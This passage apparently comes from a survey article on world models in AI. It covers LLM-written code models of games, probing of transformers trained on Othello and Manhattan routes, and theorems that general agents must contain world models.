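WorldCoder also requires the code to be optimistic, meaning that some sequence of actions must lead from the starting state to a reward according to the code. It adds this condition because matching the records is not enough to guide an agent that has never received a reward. The user still gives the agent its instruction. If that instruction is to open a door with a key, GPT-4 might write a reward function that rewards touching the key. The guess may be wrong, but acting on it at least brings the agent to the key.

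Tang and colleagues proved a limit on how long this can take. The number of actions the agent needs to reach its goal is at most

D × (K + 1)

Here D is the largest number of actions the agent could need to get from one state to another by the shortest route. K is the size of the largest set of observations in which, for each observation, some possible program gets that one wrong and all the others right. With D = 20 and K = 9, the agent needs at most 200 actions. This is because every failed plan produces an observation that the current program got wrong. There can be at most K such observations, and each takes at most D actions to reach.

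The proof assumes that the planner is perfect and that the true rules are among the programs considered. It counts actions in the world but not the work of finding a program that fits, which can be the harder part.

The main test was Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. WorldCoder built a working model from its first 50 actions for about $15, while reinforcement learning with neural networks took over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. WorldCoder could not solve very hard levels, such as those with five or more boxes. Tang and colleagues attributed this to the planner.

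GPT-4 had almost certainly read about Sokoban in training, so the 50 actions were not its only source of knowledge. To check how much this prior knowledge explained, the researchers had GPT-4 play directly, reasoning in words before each move. It solved only about 15% of basic levels. They also added teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, a rule found in no standard version of the game, and WorldCoder learned it. GPT-4's background knowledge clearly helped, but the agent also learned from what it observed.

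WorldCoder worked only in environments where states consisted of discrete symbols and the same action in the same state always had the same result.

### Many small programs

A single program has to model everything correctly, which gets harder as the world gets more complicated. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) split the world model into hundreds of small programs called experts. They tested this approach on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

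The system starts with a recording of less than a minute of play. Separate software turns each frame into a list of objects with their positions and velocities. The language model GPT-4o receives a few transitions at a time, suggests possible causes in English, and turns each one into a short Python function. One function might set a player's vertical velocity to −4 when the player touches a ladder.

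The system then converts each function into probabilities. The value that the function predicts gets a high probability, and properties that the function does not mention get equal probabilities for every value. An unmentioned property in STRIPS stays the same, whereas here the function simply has no influence on it. The full model multiplies the experts together:

p(next observation) ∝ Π pᵢ^θᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability from expert i, and θᵢ is that expert's weight. Suppose one expert with weight 1 gives odds of 9 to 1 that the player will climb, and another with weight ½ gives odds of 4 to 1 that the player will not. The weight reduces the second expert's odds to their square root, 2 to 1. The combined odds are 9 to 2 in favour of climbing, or about 82%.

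The system adjusts the weights to make the recorded transitions as probable as possible, then discards every expert whose weight is below 0.01. This removes bad rules without anyone having to find the bug. The system repeats the whole process when the agent collects new observations by playing. The model also learns some hard constraints that rule out impossible scenes, such as a player hanging beside a rope instead of on it.

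The symbolic model PoE-World learned to play Pong much faster than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that has no world model, but PPO played far better after much longer training. PoE-World lost by about 12 points on average after at most 3,000 steps of its own play, and WorldCoder lost by 17. PPO lost by the maximum of 21 after 100,000 steps but won by 17 after 20 million.

The result was different in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player needs at least 100 actions to reach the first reward, a key. PPO never reached it, even after 20 million steps. PoE-World collected the key both in the original room and in a rearranged version it had no recording of, but not reliably. It succeeded in five of nine planning attempts in the original room and four of nine in the rearranged one.

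PoE-World's model for this game had more than 4,000 lines. WorldCoder's had fewer than 100 and allowed the player to fly around the room. Even so, PoE-World predicted the entire next observation correctly on only 31% of randomly chosen frames. Removing the hard constraints barely changed that figure, but cut the planner's successes to two out of nine in both versions. Nine attempts is a small sample, but the comparison suggests that a model can be wrong about most details and still support planning if it avoids the mistakes that ruin a plan.

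Both systems used language models that are now well out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of what the method can do today. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes code as an increasingly prominent form of world model, used for board games, websites and command lines. People can check such a model separately from the language model that wrote it. Agents such as *OPINE-World* (2026) write code models of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

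### Who supplies the objects and properties

These systems remove the need to write a symbolic model by hand, which is an old complaint about the approach, but somebody still has to decide what the model is about. In WorldCoder's tests, the agent was given each door as an object with fields for whether it was open and whether it was locked. The agent had to learn how keys affect those fields, but it didn't have to work out that doors, keys and locks were the things to keep track of.

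PoE-World depended on its object software in the same way. The software read positions from the game's memory, and it made so many mistakes that Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to correct it by hand for each game, which they gave as their reason for testing only two. They also wrote the function that determines whether two objects are touching, which many of the learned rules rely on. In a forum comment, Thomas Kehrenberg and a co-author argue that getting symbols automatically has always been harder than reasoning with symbols already given. The results so far fit that view, although learning the rules was not easy until language models could write code.

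In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) supplied the concepts and all the rules, and trained a neural network only to recognise those concepts in images. In one of their grid games, the concepts were agent, goal, wall, lava, button and door. The images had no labels for these concepts. The network received only a few labels for each whole episode, such as whether the agent eventually reached the goal, and had to find an interpretation of the images consistent with the rules.

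The network could satisfy the symbolic rules without learning to recognise the concepts in them. For example, one rule states that if the agent tries to move right and stays where it is, there must be a wall on its right. A network can fully satisfy this rule by never detecting an agent. The researchers had to change the training so that the network could satisfy such a rule only by detecting the wall. With that change, their system recognised concepts much more accurately than a purely neural world model and another neurosymbolic one. It also planned more robustly, including in environments that differed from those used in training. The comparison is somewhat uneven because their system started with complete knowledge of how the game works.

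In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to have a system learn its own vocabulary. Their system, NEO, receives pairs of images from before and after a change, with no labels or descriptions. It explains each pair as a short program, written with a fixed stock of symbols that have no meaning at the start. One neural network picks a symbol, and another carries out the corresponding operation on an internal code for the image. They repeat this until the result matches the second image. Training favours the shortest program that works, which encourages operations that are useful in many cases. For example, a system can reuse "left" and "down" if it learns them separately, but not if it learns "left and down" as a single operation.

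The researchers tested whether NEO had found a general rule by having it infer a program from one pair of images and apply it to a different starting image. They report that programs transferred even when they combined operations in ways absent from the training data or were longer than any program in it.

NEO is the clearest evidence here that a system can invent part of its own symbolic vocabulary. However, its symbols have no names, so a person has to work out what each one does by watching its effects, and the operations are inside a neural network. The vocabulary covers changes rather than objects, and the researchers still chose how many symbols it could have. NEO explains a change after seeing the result, so an agent would need something more to predict the effects of its own actions.

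Tang and colleagues suggested that, for agents in the real world, pretrained object detectors or models that handle both images and text could supply the symbols. The symbolic model would then get its vocabulary from a neural network and could not reason about anything the network missed.

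## How neural networks learn models of the world, and how we can tell

In the symbolic systems described so far, a person or a separate network usually decides which objects and properties the model will track. A neural network can learn these itself, along with the rules by which they change. Designers can train it directly to predict what happens next, or they can train it on a different task, such as predicting text, and it may pick up knowledge of the world as a by-product. A model trained directly is easy to find because its designers built a separate part to hold it. Researchers have to search for a model learned as a by-product, and they often disagree about what they have found.

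### Planning in a compressed space

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. If it shows a cart on a straight track, two numbers, the cart's position and velocity, are enough to predict where it will go next. A network can learn a compressed description like this, called a latent state, and predict the next latent state instead of the next image.

Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, divides such a world model into four parts. In slightly simplified notation, where a minus sign marks the previous step, they are:

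Memory: h = H(h₋, z₋, a₋)

Encoder: z ~ E(h, x)

Transition function: ẑ ~ F(h)

Decoder: x̂ ~ D(h, z)

The memory h combines what the agent has seen and done, including its last action a₋. The agent needs the memory because a single image of the cart does not show its speed. The encoder uses the memory and the current image x to produce the latent state z. The transition function predicts that latent state from the memory alone, and training brings its prediction ẑ closer to the encoder's z. The decoder turns a latent state back into an image.

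Once the predictions are good enough, the agent can do without new images for a while. It feeds ẑ back in place of z, picks another action, and predicts again. This chain of predictions is called an imagined rollout.

Suppose the latent state of the cart consists of its position p and speed v, and the network has learned this transition:

p′ = p + v

v′ = v + a

The action a can be −1, 0 or 1. The cart is standing still at position 0, and a user wants it standing still at position 2 after three steps. Before the real cart moves, a planner can run all 27 possible sequences of three actions through the transition function and will find that only 1, 0, −1 (push, coast, brake) works.

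Real latent states may contain hundreds of unlabeled numbers, and there are usually too many action sequences to try them all. Errors also build up, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. To limit this, systems often carry out only the first action of the best plan, observe the result, and plan again.

Agents in the Dreamer series practise in imagined rollouts. Each agent learns a model that predicts latent states and rewards. Its policy then acts inside the model, and training strengthens the actions that lead to high predicted rewards. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the series showed agents can learn complex behaviour entirely in this way, and that it progressed from simple control tasks to a wide range of environments with a single algorithm.

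Oh points out that an agent can keep its model of the environment when its task changes. Zhu's notation likewise separates the model from the task.

### Predicting without pixels

Dreamer predicts in latent space, but its training also uses a decoder to rebuild the images. This pushes the latent state to keep anything that affects many pixels, whether or not it matters for acting. LeCun considers this wasteful. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), has no decoder. The difference is clearest in the error that training tries to reduce. If x and x′ are the images before and after action a, the two errors are roughly:

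Predicting pixels: ‖D(F(E(x), a)) − x′‖²

Joint embedding: ‖F(E(x), a) − E(x′)‖²

In video filmed from a moving car, the first error includes every leaf on the roadside trees. No model can predict how each leaf will move, so some of the training is wasted. With the second error, the encoder can leave the leaves out of both latent states and keep the road and the other cars.

But an encoder can reduce the second error to zero without learning anything, by turning every image into the same list of zeros. Training therefore needs another constraint to keep the latent states informative.

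Meta built the video model V-JEPA 2 on LeCun's principle, and Zidan and colleagues list it among the systems that robots can use for planning. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero goes further, since its model predicts only the quantities its planner needs. In LeCun's full design for an autonomous agent, a separate cost module, partly hand-written and partly trained, ranks the predicted outcomes.

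*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, agrees that reproducing exact pixels should not be the ultimate aim but defends reconstruction as a check. If a pedestrian is missing from the rebuilt image, the latent state may have lost the pedestrian too. The team says only testing can show how much reconstruction matters. It also warns that a video generator that produces realistic scenes can still be unreliable for control if it loses track of things out of sight.

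All these systems have explicit world models in the sense used here, because an engineer can run the transition function by itself. Their latent states are still distributed representations, so reading one requires a decoder or some other tool.

### A board recovered from lists of moves

A language model has no transition function that an engineer can take out and run. A proof shows that sufficiently capable agents must encode how their environment changes, but it does not identify where a particular network does this. The standard methods of searching for this encoding come largely from experiments with a board game.

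In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of many discs, and a disc can change colour several times in a game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to continue lists of moves from 20 million random Othello games. Each move was a token for one square. Nothing in the input indicated that the squares formed a grid or that discs had colours. After training, the network's first choice was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They also trained a version on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised the games.

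They then trained a probe, a small model that reads a specific piece of information out of a network's internal activity, to label each square black, white or empty. It mislabelled about 1.7% of the squares. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe mislabelled about 26%. This comparison is important because even random activity carries some trace of the moves, and a powerful probe can compute part of the answer itself.

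A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the internal activity until the probe's output indicated that a particular disc had the opposite colour. They then let the network finish its calculation and compared its top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves.

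The representation was simpler than Li and colleagues had thought. They had also tried linear probes, which only calculate weighted sums of the network's activity, but these were wrong about at least 20% of the squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear probes to label discs "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. Accuracy rose to 99.6%. The rules are the same for both players, so tracking the actual colours would do little to help a network that predicts moves for each in turn. Nanda and colleagues could then change a disc's owner in the network's representation by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activity at each layer, which worked as well as the earlier, more complicated edits.

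The first linear probes failed, which shows that a probe can miss a representation because the researcher looked for the wrong variable. Later work suggests that the result does not depend on one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves and found that all of them learned the board's layout.

However, Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Even late in the game, editing its internal representation of the board changed its moves, so it was still using that representation. They suggested that it also had shortcuts. For example, when only a few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so a network can do well without checking every line of discs.

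### The "bag of heuristics" reading

Some researchers think shortcuts explain most of what such networks do. In their view, a network that appears to have a world model has only a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that each work in many cases but do not form a consistent model.

A group including Adam Karvonen looked for such rules in the Othello network in 2024. Benjamin Spiegel describes one in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025): if the move B4 does not appear before A4 in the list, then B4 is empty. This rule is false whenever someone plays B4 after A4. Spiegel argues that training to predict the next token keeps only what helps with that, so if there is an easier substitute for a world model, a network will probably learn that instead.

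He suspects that language models have learned extremely detailed rules about words. Such a model could accept "the apple is in the fridge" and reject "the fridge is in the apple" based on which nouns usually go in which position, without representing the size of either object. He also doubts that the Othello result extends to language, because a description in words never determines the full state of a kitchen the way a complete list of moves determines the board.

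The second argument is a good reason not to generalise from Othello to everything a language model does. The first does less to weaken the Othello result. If many narrow rules together produce a record of the board, and changing that record changes the moves as expected, the network has a representation of the board. That representation may still be unreliable, so the rules matter most in situations that were rare in training.

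### Directions without a reliable map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that the usual evidence for world models was too easy to obtain. They imagined a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are almost never full.

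One proposed test compares longer sequences of moves. If two routes lead to the same place, a network with a consistent map should accept the same onward journeys after both. If they lead to different places, it should accept some journeys after one that it rejects after the other.

Their main test used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on journeys, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or south-west. One network learned from shortest routes, another from approximately shortest routes, and a third from random walks. All three gave valid directions for at least 96% of new journeys. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

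The researchers then introduced detours. At each turn, with 1% probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%, and to 66% when the forced turn was the one to which the network gave the lowest probability. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* quotes Keyon Vafa describing this as closing 1% of the streets, but the experiment forced wrong turns and left the street map unchanged.

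The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would put at least one detour in roughly a third of journeys. The share of valid routes fell by about the same amount, so the network seems to have rarely recovered from even a single detour.

The network that learned from random walks coped much better, with 99% of its routes still valid under the same 1% chance of a random detour. But it passed the test of accepting the same onward journeys only about half the time. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. They concluded that none of the networks had recovered the true street map.

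### A good map and a poor sense of position

Vafa and colleagues inferred the map from the directions the networks gave. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the same random-walk network and found an accurate map. From that activity, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy and could usually tell which intersection a given move would lead to.

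To test whether the network used this map, the researchers edited its activity to change the position it represented to another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the correct move from the new position. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in 8% of cases when the researchers substituted a random intersection.

Its mistakes came mostly from losing track of the taxi's current intersection. The network stores thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their codes overlap. Normally the signal for the current intersection is strong enough that the overlap doesn't matter. On long journeys, when the destination is still far away, the signal weakens and the code for a different intersection can override it. The network then outputs a move that would be legal at that other intersection but may be illegal at the taxi's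 actual location. Such situations were very rare in training. A typical training journey started nine moves from its destination, compared with 32 in the test that Vafa and colleagues used to reconstruct the map.

When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct position signal, the share of test journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate with very frequent detours rose from 63% to 72%. The explanation is therefore well supported, although the network still failed on many journeys with very frequent detours.

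In the shortest-route network, however, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections. A probe in the 2024 study had located the taxi in 91% of cases on this network, but Beckmann and colleagues used a different method and counted an intersection only if they could recognise it at least 90% of the time. In the table below, the first three rows give results from Vafa and colleagues, and the last two from Beckmann and colleagues.

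| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with a 1% chance of a random detour at each turn | 69% | 99% |
| Score for accepting the same onward journeys from the same place | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Intersections reliably identified inside the network | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Street connections correctly identified by a probe | 23.5% | 89.2% |

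The random-walk network was also larger and had more training data. Size cannot fully explain its better map, because the network trained on approximately shortest routes was just as large and had a poor map. A more likely reason is that shortest routes include few of the wrong turns a driver can make, while random walks make it useful to represent where every turn leads.

Beckmann and colleagues also found a "goal compass" in the network, a pattern of activity that represented the direction of the taxi's destination. After they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the network reached distant destinations only 23% of the time instead of 94%. This is a small example of a trained network's knowledge being partly separate from its goal-seeking. The goal was not the network's own, because the destination was part of the input.

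The two ways of learning a world model can also be combined. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, 2025) trained transformers to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token, and tested them partly on the Manhattan journeys. When Beckmann and colleagues examined a network of this kind, they could identify 95% of its street connections, compared with 82% for a network of the same size trained only to predict tokens.

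### Orbits without gravity

A network may represent the states of its world accurately without having learned the law that governs them. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that could predict planets' positions, as Kepler did, had also learned Newton's law.

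They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the sun and planets over time. Its predictions of new orbits were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error at all. They then fine-tuned it, which means training it a little further on a new task. The new task was to give the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law is:

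F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The network's predictions of force were poor. To find out what law they followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. When the researchers gave a simple model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

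They also fine-tuned the network on 100 small invented tasks in which the answer depended only on the state of the solar system. A network that organised its knowledge around that state should give similar answers for similar states. This one often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

Networks trained on Othello had a related weakness. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to draw the board, it often got discs wrong but drew a board with the correct legal moves. It had recovered "enough of" the board for its original task. The Manhattan network also gave similar codes to intersections with the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found that this similarity made the network more robust, because mistaking one such intersection for another often does no immediate harm.

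The network in the orbit study may still have a good model of orbits, even if it has no model of gravity. A planet orbiting a star follows an ellipse, and a network can continue an ellipse without calculating any forces, as Kepler did. The result does count against the hope that accurate prediction alone will lead a network to the most general explanation.

It also does not show that transformers cannot learn Newton's law. The orbit network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were next to each other. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that building a few simple assumptions into the training was enough to produce a Newtonian model. For example, nearby positions should have similar representations, and the next position should depend mainly on the recent past. How much of the past the network could use affected which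 kind of model it learned. This somewhat supports Marcus's view that built-in structure helps, although the assumptions are much more general than a law of physics or a set of symbols.

### What this means for current language models

The networks in these experiments are hard to classify as simply having or lacking a world model. Beckmann and colleagues propose studying "world modeling" as a group of abilities that can develop separately: representing the environment, tracking one's position in it, and using both to choose actions. On this view, coherence comes in degrees. The random-walk network has a good map but tracks its position unreliably, while the shortest-route network has a usable goal compass but a poor map.

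A defender of the heuristics reading could accept all of this and say that "world model" is now used too loosely. That disagreement is partly about words, but the two readings also imply different behavior in unfamiliar situations, where a coherent model should keep working and a set of shortcuts should fail. The random-walk network kept working after most detours but failed in conditions it had rarely encountered, which fits something between the two.

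The evidence about large language models is much less complete. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. The researchers also tested whether a model accepted the same further statements after two descriptions that allowed the same seating arrangements, and GPT-4 scored only 0.21 out of 1. Current models are far more capable, so this score is weak evidence about them. Still, the gap between the two results is a reason not to infer a coherent world model from correct answers alone.

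Studies that look inside language models have found representations that affect their answers, such as the sentence structures that McCoy and colleagues edited in GPT-OSS-20b. But a 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues, cited by Beckmann and colleagues, found that language models can form a representation from the text in their prompt and then sometimes fail to use it when a task requires it.

Researchers also cannot simply repeat the Othello and Manhattan tests on everyday knowledge, because those tests depend on knowing every possible state and every legal move, and nobody has listed these for a kitchen or a conversation. For now, researchers can show that a language model represents particular things and uses those representations in particular tasks, but they cannot measure how coherent its overall picture of the world is.

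## Whether a general agent must contain a world model

The Manhattan networks could give good directions with a poor map, so perhaps a capable agent does not need a world model at all. Rodney Brooks took that view in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), where he wrote that "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot can look at its surroundings whenever it needs information about them.

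Brooks was reacting to robots such as Shakey, for which Nilsson and Fikes had designed STRIPS. These robots sensed the room, built a model of it, planned inside the model and then moved. They were extremely slow, even in specially prepared rooms and with the most powerful computers available, and they used most of their computing time on perception and building the model. Brooks gave his own robots no central model. They ran many simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles, in parallel, and each behaviour responded directly to the sensors. He reported that his first robot did better on comparable tasks than the Stanford Cart, an earlier robot with a world model, and used much less computation.

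Brooks let his robots store some information from one moment to the next, but he rejected a complete internal model, which he considered impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action. He believed his approach could eventually cover human intelligence too, and called this an empirical question. However, his robots had only a few built-in jobs, whereas a general agent should be able to do whatever job someone gives it.

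### The good regulator theorem

A theorem published 20 years earlier, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), seemed to contradict Brooks. A regulator is anything that responds to disturbances to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does. Conant and Ashby defined the best regulators as those whose outcomes vary least. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds in the same way to the same state of the system, and they called this fixed correspondence between states and responses a model.

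Conant and Ashby's proof does not establish the claim in their title, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Conant and Ashby allowed that other regulators could do equally well without being models, but dismissed them as unnecessarily complex. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise the more serious problem that a regulator's response can be the same for every state. If a room's temperature stays steadiest with the heater left on one setting, the heater counts as a model of the room.

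Virgo and colleagues proved a new version of the theorem, in which an outside observer can always interpret any good regulator's internal states as beliefs about its environment, though the beliefs may be trivial. The heater's only "belief" would be that the room is in one of the states where its setting works. This explains how simple robots like Brooks's can satisfy the theorem, and it means the theorem cannot be used to determine how much a general agent has to learn.

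### A theorem about agents that accept many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind started from what an agent can do. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state never changes. They define a world model as an estimate P̂ of each of these probabilities with bounded error.

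Someone gives the agent a goal, such as reaching a certain state immediately, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of n sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, where n is the goal's depth. Some goals offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer. The better choice depends on how likely each step is to work.

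For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the failure rate. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

The theorem states that the policy of any such agent fully determines an estimate of every transition probability, with an error of at most:

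|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

Halving the error takes about four times the depth. The rows with δ = 0.9 describe a poor agent, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent. If it can maintain even that performance on goals with 501 sub-goals, its policy must contain fairly accurate information about the world.

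Rare events are the exception. For an outcome with a probability of 0.01, an error of 0.02 is twice the probability, so an agent could treat a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible and still meet the standard at that depth.

### Finding where the agent's choice switches

The proof works by giving a method for extracting the probabilities. Suppose a robot is near a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. A researcher gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

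- Step left first, then push the door 25 times, and have it open at most k times.
- Step right first, then push the door 25 times, and have it open more than k times.

Each push involves two sub-goals, getting to the door to push it and obtaining a particular result, so the depth is 51 when the first step is included. The robot's first step commits it to one alternative, so the researcher only needs to find out what that step would be for each value of k.

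When k is 6, the door has a 34% chance of opening at most six times and a 66% chance of opening more often, so the best agent steps right. When k is 7, the chances are 51% and 49%, so it steps left. The switch at 7 gives an estimate of 7/25, or 0.28, which is close to the true value of 0.3.

The switching point is less precise for an imperfect agent. With δ = 0.2, the agent may choose either alternative when k is 7, because the two are almost equally likely. But when k is 6 or 8, one alternative is about twice as likely as the other, and choosing the worse one would push the agent's failure rate over the limit. It must therefore switch at 7 or 8, which gives an estimate of 0.28 or 0.32.

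The same example shows why rare events are missing from the estimate. If the door opened on only 1% of pushes, it would have a 78% chance of staying shut all 25 times. The best agent would bet on "at most zero" openings from the start, and the estimate would be zero.

This method needs only the agent's choices, whereas a probe needs access to a network's internal activity. It matters that the agent accepts many goals, because each new goal adds another comparison. In a world with 20 states and five actions, a policy for one fixed goal may be only a list of 20 actions, which is far too little to determine the 2,000 transition probabilities. The theorem does not cover Brooks's robots, which have only a few fixed jobs.

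A sceptic could object that the goals in the proof are strange. Asking a robot to make a door open at most seven times in 25 is almost the same as asking it how likely the door is to open. A person can be an excellent cook and do badly at bets of this kind. For each transition, the proof needs success at only n goals of this type, but an agent that is general in a more ordinary sense may still not meet that condition.

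### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random movement, from 500 to 10,000 steps. They then used a simplified version of the method to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

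The average error was 0.171 for agents with 500 steps of experience and goals of depth 10, and 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps and goals of depth 200 or more. Longer goals helped much less when the agents had little experience. For the agents with 500 steps, going from depth 10 to depth 600 reduced the error only to 0.155, presumably because no method could extract more accurate knowledge than the agents had learned.

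Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The extraction still worked fairly well, which suggests that good average performance may be enough in practice. However, the researchers had built these agents to plan with an explicit world model. The extraction had no access to that model, so the experiment fairly tests the method, but it does not test whether agents trained without a world model acquire one.

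### Agents with only immediate goals

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent's goals all concern the very next state, one cannot infer any limit on a transition probability from its choices, even if the agent is perfect.

Suppose two doors lead to a garden and the agent always takes the left one. The left door might work 90% of the time and the right one 80%, or the figures might be 20% and 10%. The doors might also work equally often, with any probability from 0 to 1, since either choice would then be optimal.

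This is partly compatible with Brooks's position. A robot that only has to avoid the next collision can do so perfectly by ranking its actions, without knowing how likely each outcome is. The ranking is still knowledge about the world, but nobody could use it to simulate the world several steps ahead.

### Randomised agents and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

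For randomised agents, the failure rate has to be below one half. Otherwise the agent could toss a coin whenever it faced an either-or goal and achieve at least half the best possible success rate, though its choices would contain no information. Below that limit, the error still shrinks as goals get longer, but the guarantee is weaker. With P = 0.5, a perfect agent and 25 attempts, the bound is about 0.18 instead of 0.10.

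The result for hidden states is more surprising because it holds even when the agent cannot tell any state from any other. This is possible because the goals have no time limit. A robot that wanders at random in complete darkness will eventually reach the door and push it 25 times, even without knowing where it is. It only needs to know whether the door is likely to open more than k times, so that it can pick the right first step. It may achieve the goal without detecting that it has done so, since the goal refers to the true state of the door, not to what the robot observes.

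Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd. If goals referred only to observations and every state looked the same, a perfect agent would need no transition probabilities. The result might also fail if the agent had to hurry. Real robots usually have to hurry and can check their success only by observation, so the extension is weak evidence that they must model what they cannot see.

Cifuentes partly answered the complaint about strange goals by proving that it is enough for the agent to handle goals with two alternatives, a run of successes or a run of failures. The sticky door has a 0.3 chance of opening on each try, so the chance of failing three times in a row is 0.34, and four times in a row, 0.24. The best agent will therefore choose three failures over one success, but one success over four failures. Those two choices alone show that P is between 0.28 and 0.32.

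### Uneven ability

The theorem assumes a single failure rate for every goal, but actual agents are good at some things and bad at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that this assumption fails for imperfect agents that choose each action without randomness, based only on the current state and the goal. For any failure rate below 1, such an agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal.

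This is plausible because small shortfalls compound. An agent that is 99% as likely as the best agent to complete each of 500 steps has less than 1% of the best agent's chance of completing them all. A large enough n makes the error in the formula arbitrarily small, but an imperfect agent of this type cannot meet the formula's condition at every n.

Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. They use goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. If the agent's failure rate on those goals is below one half, the error is at most:

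1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With P = 0.5, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.04. The second term does not shrink as n grows, so longer goals cannot make up for mediocre performance. The certification procedure also requires the true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent in an environment that somebody already understands.

On this account, a general agent has accurate knowledge of some parts of its world and may be wrong about the rest. A shopping agent needs accurate knowledge of the login and checkout pages but can be completely mistaken about pages it never uses. This is consistent with Brooks's claim that an agent can act competently without a complete model, but not with his view that robots could do without internal models.

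### What kind of model this is

The conference poster *General agents need world models*, by Richens, Abel and colleagues, sums up the consequence of their theorem as "No model-free path to AGI". The theorem concerns what the finished agent's policy must contain, and a model-free method such as PPO, which builds no separate world model, may well put the necessary information there. The slogan is therefore too strong if it means that such methods cannot produce a general agent.

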